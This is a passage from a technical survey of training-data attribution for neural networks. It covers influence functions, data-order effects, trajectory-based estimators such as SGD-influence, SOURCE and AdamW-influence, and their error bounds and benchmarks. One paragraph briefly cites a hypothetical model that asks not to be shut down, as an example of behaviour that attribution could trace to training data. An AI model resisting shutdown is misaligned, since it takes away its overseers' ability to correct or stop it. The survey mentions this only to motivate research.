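They repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and report the same qualitative patterns. For the choice of behaviour, $\tau$ was 0.944 between loss and hard margin and 0.501 between loss and logit. For the training process, the values corresponding to the last two in the table were 0.970 and 0.058.

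On FashionMNIST, the rankings from removing examples and from adding weight to them agreed almost perfectly for small weights and less well for large ones. On CIFAR-10, $\tau$ was $-0.052$ for an added weight of 0.001 and 0.060 for a weight of 0.1. Adding a small weight should have nearly the opposite effect to removal, so a mismatch between targets can't easily explain the near-zero correlations on CIFAR-10.

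Unfinished training is a more likely explanation. After 50 epochs of SGD, the network may not have reached a minimum, and both measurements then optimized it further. The effect of this extra optimization could have hidden the much smaller effect of one example. It would also explain why the two measurements had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the candidates, because further optimization changes the loss in the same direction in both, but the comparison reverses the sign for removal. If this is right, part of the CIFAR-10 check measured the problem that two-stage retraining is meant to remove.

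The choice of behaviour also matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and used LiSSA to look for the mislabelled images. They scored the rankings by average precision, which would be about 0.20 for a random order. With the same model and solver, it was 0.535 when they estimated influence on the loss for a set of correctly labelled images, 0.421 for the logit and 0.587 for the hard margin. For another attribution method, the logit worked best. So changing the measure of behaviour could help a developer as much as putting a lot of effort into a better inverse Hessian.

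### Which question the user has

A user looking for labelling mistakes can check the highest-ranked examples directly, without knowing what retraining would do. A ranking that finds more mistakes is better, whatever quantity it was meant to estimate. The same applies to fixing a prediction with a few fine-tuning steps. For someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know which data it is currently sensitive to, the natural standard is the effect of further training, and retraining from scratch may be impossible.

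However, a finished model's sensitivity to an example can be a poor guide to how much the model learned from it. In the earlier two-parameter model, the perfectly fitted example was essential to what the model learned but has no influence on the finished model.

Many questions about AI systems concern what a model learned and from which data. The online post *Influence functions* gives the example of a model that asks not to be shut down. It may do so because it has generalized that staying on helps in reaching goals, or because its training data contain many texts in which AIs make this request. A high influence score for such texts would make the second explanation more plausible. Finding out whether the model would have made the request without those texts would require training a model without them.

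Sindlinger and colleagues included this kind of check in their search for sentences with a particular grammatical feature or fact. They trained two language models from the same initialization, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model preferred correct test sentences to incorrect ones, they took this as evidence that it had learned the feature or fact from the removed sentences.

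Retraining is also the only direct test of a decision to change the dataset. Li and colleagues removed the 10% of training images that LiSSA ranked as most harmful when using the hard margin, then retrained the ResNet-18 from scratch. Its test accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, while removing random images lowered it. The post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* suggests using influence functions in roughly this way, to form hypotheses about how changing the data would change a model's behaviour. Testing such a hypothesis requires more than one retraining run if the order of the data or the random seed can change the result.

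## Data order and the assumption that it does not matter

Influence functions ignore the order of the training data, but the effect of removing an example can depend on when the model trained on it.

### Algorithms that ignore order

Formally, a training algorithm $A$, which takes a list of examples and returns a model, is permutation invariant if

$$A(z_1,\dots,z_n)=A(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n)})$$

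for every list of examples and every reordering $\pi$. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in a study of how well learning algorithms generalize, call these algorithms symmetric and restrict their analysis to them.

Algorithms that find the unique minimum of a strongly convex loss are permutation invariant. Gradient descent is too if it uses the whole dataset at every step and always starts from the same point, even if the loss has many minima or training stops early, because each step depends only on the sum of the gradients.

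When we train on minibatches, the result can depend on the order of the data. Suppose we fit a number $\theta$ to two measurements, 0 and 10, with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. We start at 0 and use one measurement at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current measurement. The order 0, 10 ends at 5, while the order 10, 0 ends at 2.5. The difference persists after many passes, when the first order ends each pass at about 6.67 and the second at about 3.33, even though the average loss is strongly convex with its minimum at 5. A suitably shrinking learning rate would bring both orders to 5.

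Large language model training is further from this ideal. Developers often train on each document only once, so there are no later passes to even out the effect of order. They also tend to train in stages, with general web text first and smaller collections of mathematics, code or other selected text near the end.

### Order within a run and variation between runs

Most training code shuffles the data at random. The distribution of models over many runs is then permutation invariant, because every order is equally likely however the dataset was originally listed. A single run still depends on the order it used. Two copies of an example therefore have the same average effect, even if one has a much larger effect than the other in a particular run.

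If training is staged so that every run ends with mathematics, a copy of an example in the final stage may have a larger effect than a copy in the first stage, whatever the random seed. Averaging over seeds would not remove this difference, so the effect of position is separate from the variation between seeds.

Which of the two effects matters depends on the user's question. Wang and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on the timing of influence that someone who deploys a model wants to know how the data affected that model, rather than the average model the same procedure would produce. The average is more relevant to someone deciding which data to include in the next training run, whose order and seed may differ.

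### Removing an example from one step

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines influence for a particular training run. It compares the actual run with a counterfactual one that has the same initialization, minibatches and learning rates but skips one example's gradient whenever that example comes up. The example's SGD-influence is the difference in parameters between the two runs. Wang and colleagues skip the example at only one step and call the resulting change in test loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out score. The two definitions use the same counterfactual run if training makes a single pass through the data.

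This comparison is more controlled than ordinary retraining, where deleting an example can move all the later examples up by one place and so change every later minibatch. Here the example's place stays empty, and the sum of the remaining gradients is still divided by the original batch size $B$.

To estimate the result without a second run, suppose that $z_k$ is in the minibatch at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the actual run, $\theta'_t$ those of the counterfactual run, and $\delta_t=\theta'_t-\theta_t$. The runs are identical up to step $s$, and skipping the gradient then separates them by exactly

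$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta_s).$$

From then on, both runs use the same minibatches but compute the gradients at slightly different parameters. If $L_t$ is the average loss on minibatch $t$ and $H_t$ is its Hessian at $\theta_t$, then

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta_t\big[\nabla L_t(\theta'_t)-\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big]\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t.$$

The approximation treats the gradient as a linear function of the parameters between the two runs, which is exact for a quadratic loss. Applying it to every later step gives

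$$\delta_T\approx(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta_s).$$

The inner product of $\delta_T$ with the test gradient $\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)$ estimates the change in test loss. If training uses the example several times, Hara and colleagues sum the estimates for each use. An influence function, by contrast, gives the same score whether the example is left out of the last pass or all of them.

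This formula needs neither a minimum nor an invertible Hessian. It uses the example's gradient at the time of training, whereas the influence function uses the gradient at the final parameters. With a small learning rate, each later step shrinks the example's effect in directions of positive curvature and amplifies it in directions of negative curvature. In the earlier loss with minima at $-1$ and 1, the curvature at the top of the hump is $-1$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a small difference between two runs there grows by 10% per step.

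The formula also requires a record of the run, so Hara and colleagues save the parameters, learning rate and list of examples at every step, then work backwards from the test gradient. One backward pass gives a score for every training example for that test gradient.

### Two copies with different effects

Suppose a model with one parameter trains for 50 steps, numbered 0 to 49, on one example per step. The curvature is 1 throughout and the learning rate is 0.1, so each step multiplies any existing difference between runs by 0.9. Two identical examples, at steps 0 and 40, each have a gradient of 1 when the model trains on them.

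Skipping the first copy changes the final parameter by $0.1\times0.9^{49}\approx0.0006$. Skipping the second changes it by $0.1\times0.9^{9}\approx0.0387$, about 68 times as much. If the final gradient is also 1, the influence function predicts a change of $1/50=0.02$ for both.

The influence estimate is close to the average effect over all 50 possible positions, which is 0.0199. Wang and colleagues show more generally that an influence function approximates the average of the product formula over positions if the run is long, the learning rate is constant, and the parameters and curvature at every step are close to their final values. In the example, the average is about 35 times too large for the early copy and about half the true value for the late one.

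A later position doesn't always mean a larger effect. The next table shows what happens if the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 at step 40.

| Position of the example | Effect, constant learning rate | Effect, learning rate falls at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Step 39 | 0.0349 | 0.0990 |
| Step 40 | 0.0387 | 0.0010 |
| Influence estimate for any position | 0.02 | 0.02 |

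The best position for an example is just before the drop, because the example still causes a large update there and the small steps that follow barely reduce its effect.

### Retraining language models in different orders

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in language models with 610 million parameters. They trained ten models under each of three learning-rate schedules. Every model trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture, and each of the ten received the mixture in a different tenth of training. In one schedule, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The loss on new code was lowest when the mixture came before this drop, even though the general training loss fell steadily after it.

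Measuring a finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order of training, could show where to place the code-rich mixture. The best tenth of training was the one where this loss was lowest. The position of this minimum depended on the learning-rate schedule and on weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and with them the contribution of earlier updates.

The learning rate can reverse which of two orders is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) trained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on a further 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematical text. When the learning rate decayed throughout this second phase, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With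 a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was best. The two-copy calculation would suggest this result, since late examples benefit from having few steps after them but lose that advantage if their own steps are very small. The lowest losses came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics entered and reducing it only near the end.

The effect of data order can be hard to separate from the effect of which data is used. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports training runs that presented text from easy to difficult and performed best before they ended. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the text each run had used up to its best point, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled text gave better results than a random sample of the full dataset, so selection helped, but the original order did better still.

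The size of these effects may depend on the model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, using the Pythia family of language models. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also grouped the text by source, so the experiment can't show whether difficulty or source was responsible.

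These experiments all moved large amounts of text, and none measured the effect of moving a single example. Retraining for every possible order is impossible, so *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses first- and second-order approximations of the optimizer's updates to estimate the parameters that a different order would produce.

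### Influence at different stages of training

Wang and colleagues used the product formula to estimate the influence of individual examples on Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model. They trained it on 1% of the Pile, a large and varied text dataset, and averaged the scores in each batch. Influence on the final model's validation loss was very high briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end.

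The proposed explanation for the early peak is that gradients are large at the start of training. They soon become much smaller, as does the curvature estimated from them, so later steps do less to shrink the effect of the first examples. After this phase, gradients change slowly, and an example's influence depends more on how many steps follow it. Influence also depends on the content of those steps. An early document about quantum computing loses more of its influence if many similar documents come later, because the model would have learned much the same from them.

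However, the curve doesn't show each batch's actual effect, because Wang and colleagues divided the scores by the learning rate. The learning rate rose from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and then gradually fell, so dividing by it raises both ends of the curve relative to the steps just after the learning rate peaked. In the two-copy example with the drop, the same division would make steps 39 and 40 look equally influential, though their actual effects differ by a factor of 100.

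To test whether the early and late stages matter most, they trained Pythia-410M with a batch selection procedure that drew twice as many examples as needed at each step and kept the half whose gradients were most similar to those of a validation batch. Using it only for the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from using it throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Using it only in the early stage, which they describe as under 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement.

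This supports the idea that choices in the middle of training matter less, but it doesn't directly test the influence scores. The model trained on the whole dataset in every case, so the procedure affected only the timing of each example. The reported savings are also hard to reconcile with the timing. If 2,000 steps are under 4% of training, the run has more than 50,000 steps, and most of them come after step 20,000.

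The scores are estimates. Besides the linear approximation, Wang and colleagues treated AdamW as plain SGD, replaced the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton approximation, and compressed the gradients with random projections. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared similar estimates with actual counterfactual runs on small image classifiers. The estimates were least accurate for the earliest steps, so the early peak is the least certain part of the curve.

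Experiments by Bergsma and colleagues give another reason to doubt the early peak, since their finished models did about as well on the earliest training batches as on unseen text. An early peak is still possible, because the first batches could improve the model's general performance without being memorized. The late rise isn't universal either. It was absent when Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, but present when they used a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles.

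In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that timing matters. They trained a small linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. It learned broad categories first, then finer ones. The dog example helped the network learn about a sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog showed a similar pattern over time.

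They also removed examples only during short periods of training. The loss changed most when the removal coincided with the predicted peak in influence. In a small language model, they gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns. This sped up the formation of induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The effect was much larger when the extra weight was applied as the heads were starting to form than when it was applied earlier.

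These experiments measure influence on the model during training, and an effect at one stage may disappear by the end. Lee and colleagues also warn that adding up an example's effects over a whole run can hide its importance, since a helpful effect at one stage can cancel a harmful one at another.

### When removing an example changes the later data

The trajectory-specific score assumes that all later data stay the same. This isn't realistic if the model helps determine what it trains on next. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns from the results of its own actions, and the batch-selection procedure that Wang and colleagues used chooses examples using the current model's gradients.

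*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals for this setting, replay and intervention. Both skip the update from one observation, but replay then uses the recorded data, while intervention lets the changed learner collect new data.

For example, suppose a learner estimates the rewards of two options, A and B. The reward is always 0 for A and 1 for B, but the learner starts with estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. In each round, it tries the option with the higher estimate and moves that estimate halfway to the reward it receives. In the actual run, the learner tries A first, lowers A's estimate to 0.25, and then tries B. The table shows what happens if we skip the first update.

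| Run | Option in round 2 | Final estimate for A | Final estimate for B | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| Replay | B, from the record | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.600 |
| Intervention | A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |

In replay, the first update has no effect on what the learner learns about B, but without that update the learner would never have tried B. The replayed and actual effects on the average estimate have opposite signs. Rege proves that such reversals can also occur in a standard two-round problem with random rewards and gradual updates.

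The effect of an intervention equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in which data the learner is likely to collect. Rege proves that replay can't provide this correction in general, even if we know how likely each sequence of later data was in the original run and what replay would give for it, because two environments can be identical in all these respects and still respond differently to a changed learner.

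The correction can be calculated from recorded data if the learner affects its future data only through its choice of actions and the probabilities of those choices are known. The calculation gives more weight to recorded sequences that the changed learner would have been more likely than the original to produce. It fails if the changed learner could take actions that the original never would. In the table, for example, the original learner had no chance of trying A in the second round.

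Replay can still be a good approximation when updates are small. In Rege's two-option model, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the learner keeps a reasonable chance of trying either option.

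## Errors in estimators that approximate the training trajectory

The product formula carries the effect of a skipped gradient through every later training step, so it does not assume that training converges. But it is still a first-order approximation and can fail as badly as an influence function. In the earlier loss with two minima, for example, skipping one early gradient could move the parameter from 0.1 to $-0.02$ and make training converge to $-1$ instead of 1, a true effect of $-2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula's estimate of the difference starts at $-0.12$, grows about fourfold and then shrinks towards zero as the actual run converges to 1.

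The formula also requires the parameters from every training step, which would take up about 80 terabytes for a model with 410 million parameters trained for 50,000 steps. Practical estimators therefore omit or simplify part of the trajectory, which adds further errors.

### TracIn and SGD-influence

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the simplest of these estimators. It credits a training example with the fall in test loss at the steps that used it:

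$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_k)=\sum_{t:\,z_k\in\mathcal B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta_t).$$

In practice, users compute the gradient products at a few saved checkpoints instead of at every step. The method needs no Hessian, but it ignores how later training steps change the effect of an update.

TracIn therefore estimates a different quantity from the one leave-one-out retraining measures. If every step uses one example, the exact falls in test loss that TracIn approximates at each step add up to the total fall over training. The first example to teach the model something gets the credit, even if later examples would have taught it the same thing. As Bae, Lin and colleagues note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, TracIn's connection to the effect of removing an example is unclear, although it has worked well for finding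 mislabelled data and choosing fine-tuning data.

SGD-influence, by contrast, applies the product formula with the Hessian of every minibatch. Hara and colleagues avoided storing these Hessians by computing only their products with a vector. They tested the method on logistic regressions and on networks with two layers of eight units, each trained on 200 examples. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between the estimated effects and the effects measured in actual counterfactual runs, averaged over 100 random draws of the data.

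| Data | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, influence function | Network, SGD-influence | Network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two computer forums) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (digits 1 and 7) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better throughout, as one would expect when the estimates are compared with the counterfactual run, which is what it is designed to estimate. The influence functions for the networks also used strong damping of 1.0. But even with the exact Hessian and a complete record of training, SGD-influence was much less accurate for the networks than for logistic regression on two of the three datasets.

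For larger networks, Hara and colleagues traced only the last of 20 passes through the data. This did about as well as tracing the whole run when they used the scores to find and remove harmful images. However, in the main experiment they removed those images only from the last pass, so the result doesn't show that tracing one pass is enough to estimate the effect of never training on an image.

### Data value embedding

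Wang and colleagues made the product formula cheaper by replacing each minibatch Hessian with an average of gradient outer products, $\frac1B\sum_z g_t(z)\,g_t(z)^{\top}$, where $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at step $t$. If $v_s(z)$ is the estimated change in the final parameters from skipping $z$ at step $s$, the product formula becomes

$$v_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[g_s(z)-\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z'\in\mathcal B_t}\big(g_t(z')^{\top}g_s(z)\big)\,v_t(z')\Big].$$

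The vector $v_s(z)$ is the example's data value embedding. It depends only on gradients and on the embeddings of later examples, so one pass backwards through training computes every embedding. The example's influence on any test example is then an inner product of $v_s(z)$ with the test example's gradient.

To save space, Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and ignore interactions between layers. For a 410-million-parameter language model, they computed embeddings for 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGra, an efficient implementation of influence functions. LoGra has to recompute every training gradient at the final parameters, whereas data value embedding uses gradients saved during training.

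The outer products can be a poor substitute for curvature. In a two-class problem, an example whose correct label has probability $p$ contributes to the Gauss-Newton Hessian with weight $p(1-p)$, but to the outer products with weight $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.99$ the second weight is 99 times smaller. The two weights agree on average if the model's probabilities match how often the labels occur. A network that has memorized its training labels is confident and nearly always right on them, so the outer products understate the curvature and therefore how much later training shrinks an early example's effect. The problem should be smaller for a language model that sees each document once.

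Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with actual counterfactual runs only on a small MNIST network trained with SGD. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the actual effects, whether an example was left out of just the last training pass or all three. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the actual effects in both cases.

### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the learning rate, the average Hessian and the example's average gradient as constant within each one. It also treats the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent.

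Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, and a direction in parameter space with curvature $m$. Each step multiplies an existing difference between two runs by $1-\eta m$, so the whole segment multiplies it by about $e^{-\eta Km}$. Removing an example with gradient $g$ during this segment creates a new difference of

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{1-e^{-\eta Km}}{m}\,g.$$

SOURCE shrinks this difference by the exponential factor of every later segment, then sums the results over all segments. EK-FAC makes the calculation practical by supplying approximate eigenvectors and curvatures for each segment.

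With a single segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function. Where the curvature $m$ is high, the fraction in the formula is about $1/m$, as in an influence function. In a nearly flat direction it is about $\eta K$, because the parameters have not had time to move further. Adding damping of $1/(\eta K)$ to an influence function has a similar effect. For example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to damping of 0.01. In a direction with curvature 0.001, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by 95 and the damped formula by 91, whereas the undamped formula multiplies it by 1,000. One can therefore use the length of training to choose the damping.

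SOURCE ignores an example's exact position and estimates its average effect over random choices of minibatches. The next table shows the results of several estimators on the earlier example of two identical copies in a 50-step run, assuming the test gradient is 1 throughout. For SOURCE with two segments, each half of the run counts as a separate dataset of 25 examples.

| Estimate | Copy at step 0 | Copy at step 40 |
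|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 0.0006 | 0.0387 |
| SGD-influence | 0.0006 | 0.0387 |
| SOURCE, two segments | 0.0030 | 0.0367 |
| SOURCE, one segment | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| Influence function | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| TracIn | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

Two segments are enough to distinguish the copies, although the estimate for the first copy is still about five times too large. More segments would reduce the error but require more checkpoints and computation. With C checkpoints, the standard version of SOURCE takes C times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version, which averages parameters within each of L segments, takes L times as much.

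Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and representation similarity, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on random halves of the data. The tasks fell into three groups:

- **Fully trained models:** regression, image classification and text classification, with three segments for SOURCE.
- **Unfinished training:** networks trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted targets or with 30% of the examples relabelled.
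- **Training in two stages:** networks trained on one set of images and then another, with the aim of attributing the final model's behaviour to the first set.

SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used one trained model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 when each used ten. Its advantage was largest for unfinished and two-stage training, where SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten.

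In a second test, they removed the training examples that each method scored highest for a correctly classified test example, then retrained to see whether the model misclassified it. Removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE changed more predictions than removing the same number ranked highest by any other method.

These results are good evidence that information about the trajectory helps predict the results of retraining. But the two-stage comparison was bound to favour SOURCE, since influence functions and TRAK had to treat both stages as one large dataset. The LDS also averages over several training runs, which matches the average effect that SOURCE estimates. The experiments therefore don't test whether SOURCE can explain one particular run.

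### Removing an example more than once

If training makes several passes through the data, SGD-influence adds up the estimated effects of skipping an example on each pass. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, point out that this leaves out an interaction. By the second pass, the counterfactual run has different parameters, and the skipped example no longer contributes to the curvature that acts on this difference. Their estimator, ACC-SGD-IE, subtracts the example's own Hessian whenever the example comes up:

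$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\Big(I-\eta_tH_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla^2\ell(z_k,\theta_t)\Big)\delta_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta_t).$$

At steps that don't use the example, the two extra terms drop out.

The missing term is another form of the leverage error from linear regression. In the example of averaging ten measurements, suppose that every training step uses all ten. After convergence, SGD-influence predicts that removing the measurement of 14 changes the parameter by $-0.9$, the same as the influence function. ACC-SGD-IE gives the exact change, $-1$.

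Shi and colleagues tested the correction on the same three data sources as the earlier SGD-influence experiments, with 400 training examples and 20 random seeds. For logistic regression, Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.91 to 0.97 on 20 Newsgroups and by about 0.01 or less on the other two. For small neural networks, it rose from 0.41 to 0.42 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.26 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.40 to 0.41 on MNIST. These gains are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was at least 0.13. The correction matters more in long training, where it roughly halved the typical error for networks. But most of the ranking error in these networks must have another cause.

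The correction also requires a lot of computation. SGD-influence can score every example with one backward pass because all examples share the same minibatch Hessians. ACC-SGD-IE changes the Hessian differently for each example, so it needs a separate Hessian-vector product for every example at every step. Exact retraining for every example takes one minibatch gradient per example and step, which usually requires less computation than a Hessian-vector product. Without further shortcuts, the estimator therefore saves no computation over exact retraining. Shi and colleagues suggest several shortcuts, such as using only the last layer or applying the correction at random steps.

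Their theoretical comparison has a more basic problem. They state that, for strongly convex losses, the error of SGD-influence falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and the error of ACC-SGD-IE falls exponentially. The first claim is false for the ten measurements. If training starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other nine measurements are all 4, the stated bound is below 0.03 after 100 steps, but the actual error is 0.1 and does not fall with further training.

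### Theoretical error bounds

Several papers prove upper bounds on the distance between the estimated and actual changes in the parameters. The table compares four of these bounds. $G$ is the largest possible gradient, $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters, and $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature.

| Estimator | Main conditions | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence, convex loss | One pass; curvature between $\lambda>0$ and $\Lambda$; learning rate at most $1/\Lambda$ | $\sqrt{2\big(h(\lambda)^2+h(\Lambda)^2\big)}$ |
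| SGD-influence, non-convex loss | Constant learning rate proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt T$ | $\frac{\gamma^2TG^2L}{\Lambda}\,e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}$ |
| Product formula, non-convex loss | Learning rate $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ and curvature at most $\Lambda/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ | $\frac{32}{3}G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}$ |
| Diff-In, non-convex loss | Gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters; parameters stay within distance $D$ of their start | $2T^2(T+1)\beta D+T^2G/N$ |

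The first two bounds come from Hara and colleagues. In the convex case, $h(a)$ is the size of the skipped update after every later step has shrunk it by a factor of $1-\eta_ta$. The bound becomes smaller as more steps follow the example, but so does the actual effect, which can't be larger than $h(\lambda)$. The bound is always more than 1.4 times $h(\lambda)$, so an estimator that always predicted no change would have a better guarantee.

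For non-convex losses, the bound allows strong negative curvature at every step, which would make a small difference between runs grow exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.01, a maximum curvature of 1 and 10,000 steps, the bound's exponential factor alone is about $10^{43}$ if the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1.

Wang and colleagues call this bound "very loose" and replace it with the third one, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. The improvement comes from the assumed schedule, which makes the steps smaller in longer runs. The learning rates therefore never add up to more than $2C$, and the parameters can move only a limited distance. The proof also assumes that curvature falls steadily during training, which Wang and colleagues justify by arguing that the loss tends to be flatter near minima.

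Even under these conditions, the bound stays the same as training gets longer, while the effect of a single update shrinks. With $G=C=L=1$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is over 1,000 times the largest effect that skipping one gradient could have, provided the curvature limit also holds between the two runs. It is this loose because the proof limits the distance between the runs by the total distance both could have travelled, rather than by the effect of one skipped gradient.

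*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fourth bound. Its estimator, Diff-In, adds up the changes in an example's effect from one step to the next, approximating each change with products of Hessians and gradients. The error bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. Tan and colleagues present this as an advantage over the exponential growth for SGD-influence, but two runs that each stay within $D$ of the same starting point can't be more than $2D$ apart. With $\beta=1$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is about $10^{12}$ times that distance.

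Tan and colleagues describe their bound as a worst case and report that Diff-In works well in practice. They used Diff-In to select training images after 50, 100 and 200 epochs, and models trained on the selected images reached 61.7%, 61.4% and 62.4% accuracy, respectively. Longer training therefore did not harm the selection, but these accuracies do not measure the error in the influence estimates.

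All four bounds are too loose for users to judge whether to trust an estimate. Users also can't rank the methods by comparing their bounds, because a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error.

### The wrong optimizer

Deng and colleagues measured the errors directly, by comparing estimates with actual counterfactual runs. They divide the errors into three groups:

- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. A training log is enough to get the minibatches, data order and learning rates right, which leaves the optimizer as the main problem.
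- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations such as the first-order Taylor expansion.
- **System errors** come from rounding and from operations on graphics processors that don't give exactly the same result each time. They also affect the counterfactual runs themselves, so a better formula can't remove them.

The product formula describes SGD, but developers train most modern language models with AdamW. This optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

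$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

It then corrects both averages for having started at zero, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, and updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t w)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where $w$ sets the weight decay and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

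Under SGD, skipping an example changes one update in proportion to the example's gradient. Under AdamW, it also changes the running averages of the gradients and squared gradients, which affect later updates. AdamW divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients are always near 0.001 moves about as fast as one whose gradients are always near 1.

The mismatch between the SGD formula and AdamW can be large at the first step of training, when $\hat m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its absolute value. AdamW then moves each parameter up or down by almost exactly the learning rate. Removing an example therefore has almost no immediate effect on a parameter unless it reverses the sign of that parameter's average gradient, but the SGD formula predicts an effect for every example with a nonzero gradient.

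Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence to correct this. It removes the example from the minibatch gradient, then tracks the resulting first-order changes in the parameters and in both running averages. Like data value embedding, it uses gradient outer products for the curvature and works backwards through training. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as the SGD version.

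AdamW scales each parameter separately, and random projections would mix the parameters together. For larger models, AdamW-influence therefore averages scores computed on several random subsets of the parameters.

### How accurate the estimates are

The first tests trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers of 16 units and a small convolutional network (CNN), each on 4,992 MNIST images for one pass of 78 steps. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of 200 training images, averaged over 500 validation images. The SGD-influence scores come from the efficient version with gradient outer products.

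| Network | Learning rate | Trained with AdamW: AdamW-influence | Trained with AdamW: SGD-influence | Trained with SGD: AdamW-influence | Trained with SGD: SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $10^{-2}$ | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| MLP | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.707 |
| MLP | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 | 0.447 | 0.939 |
| MLP | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.968 |
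| MLP | $10^{-6}$ | 0.948 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.969 |
| CNN | $10^{-2}$ | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.389 |
| CNN | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.808 |
| CNN | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.599 |
| CNN | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.613 |
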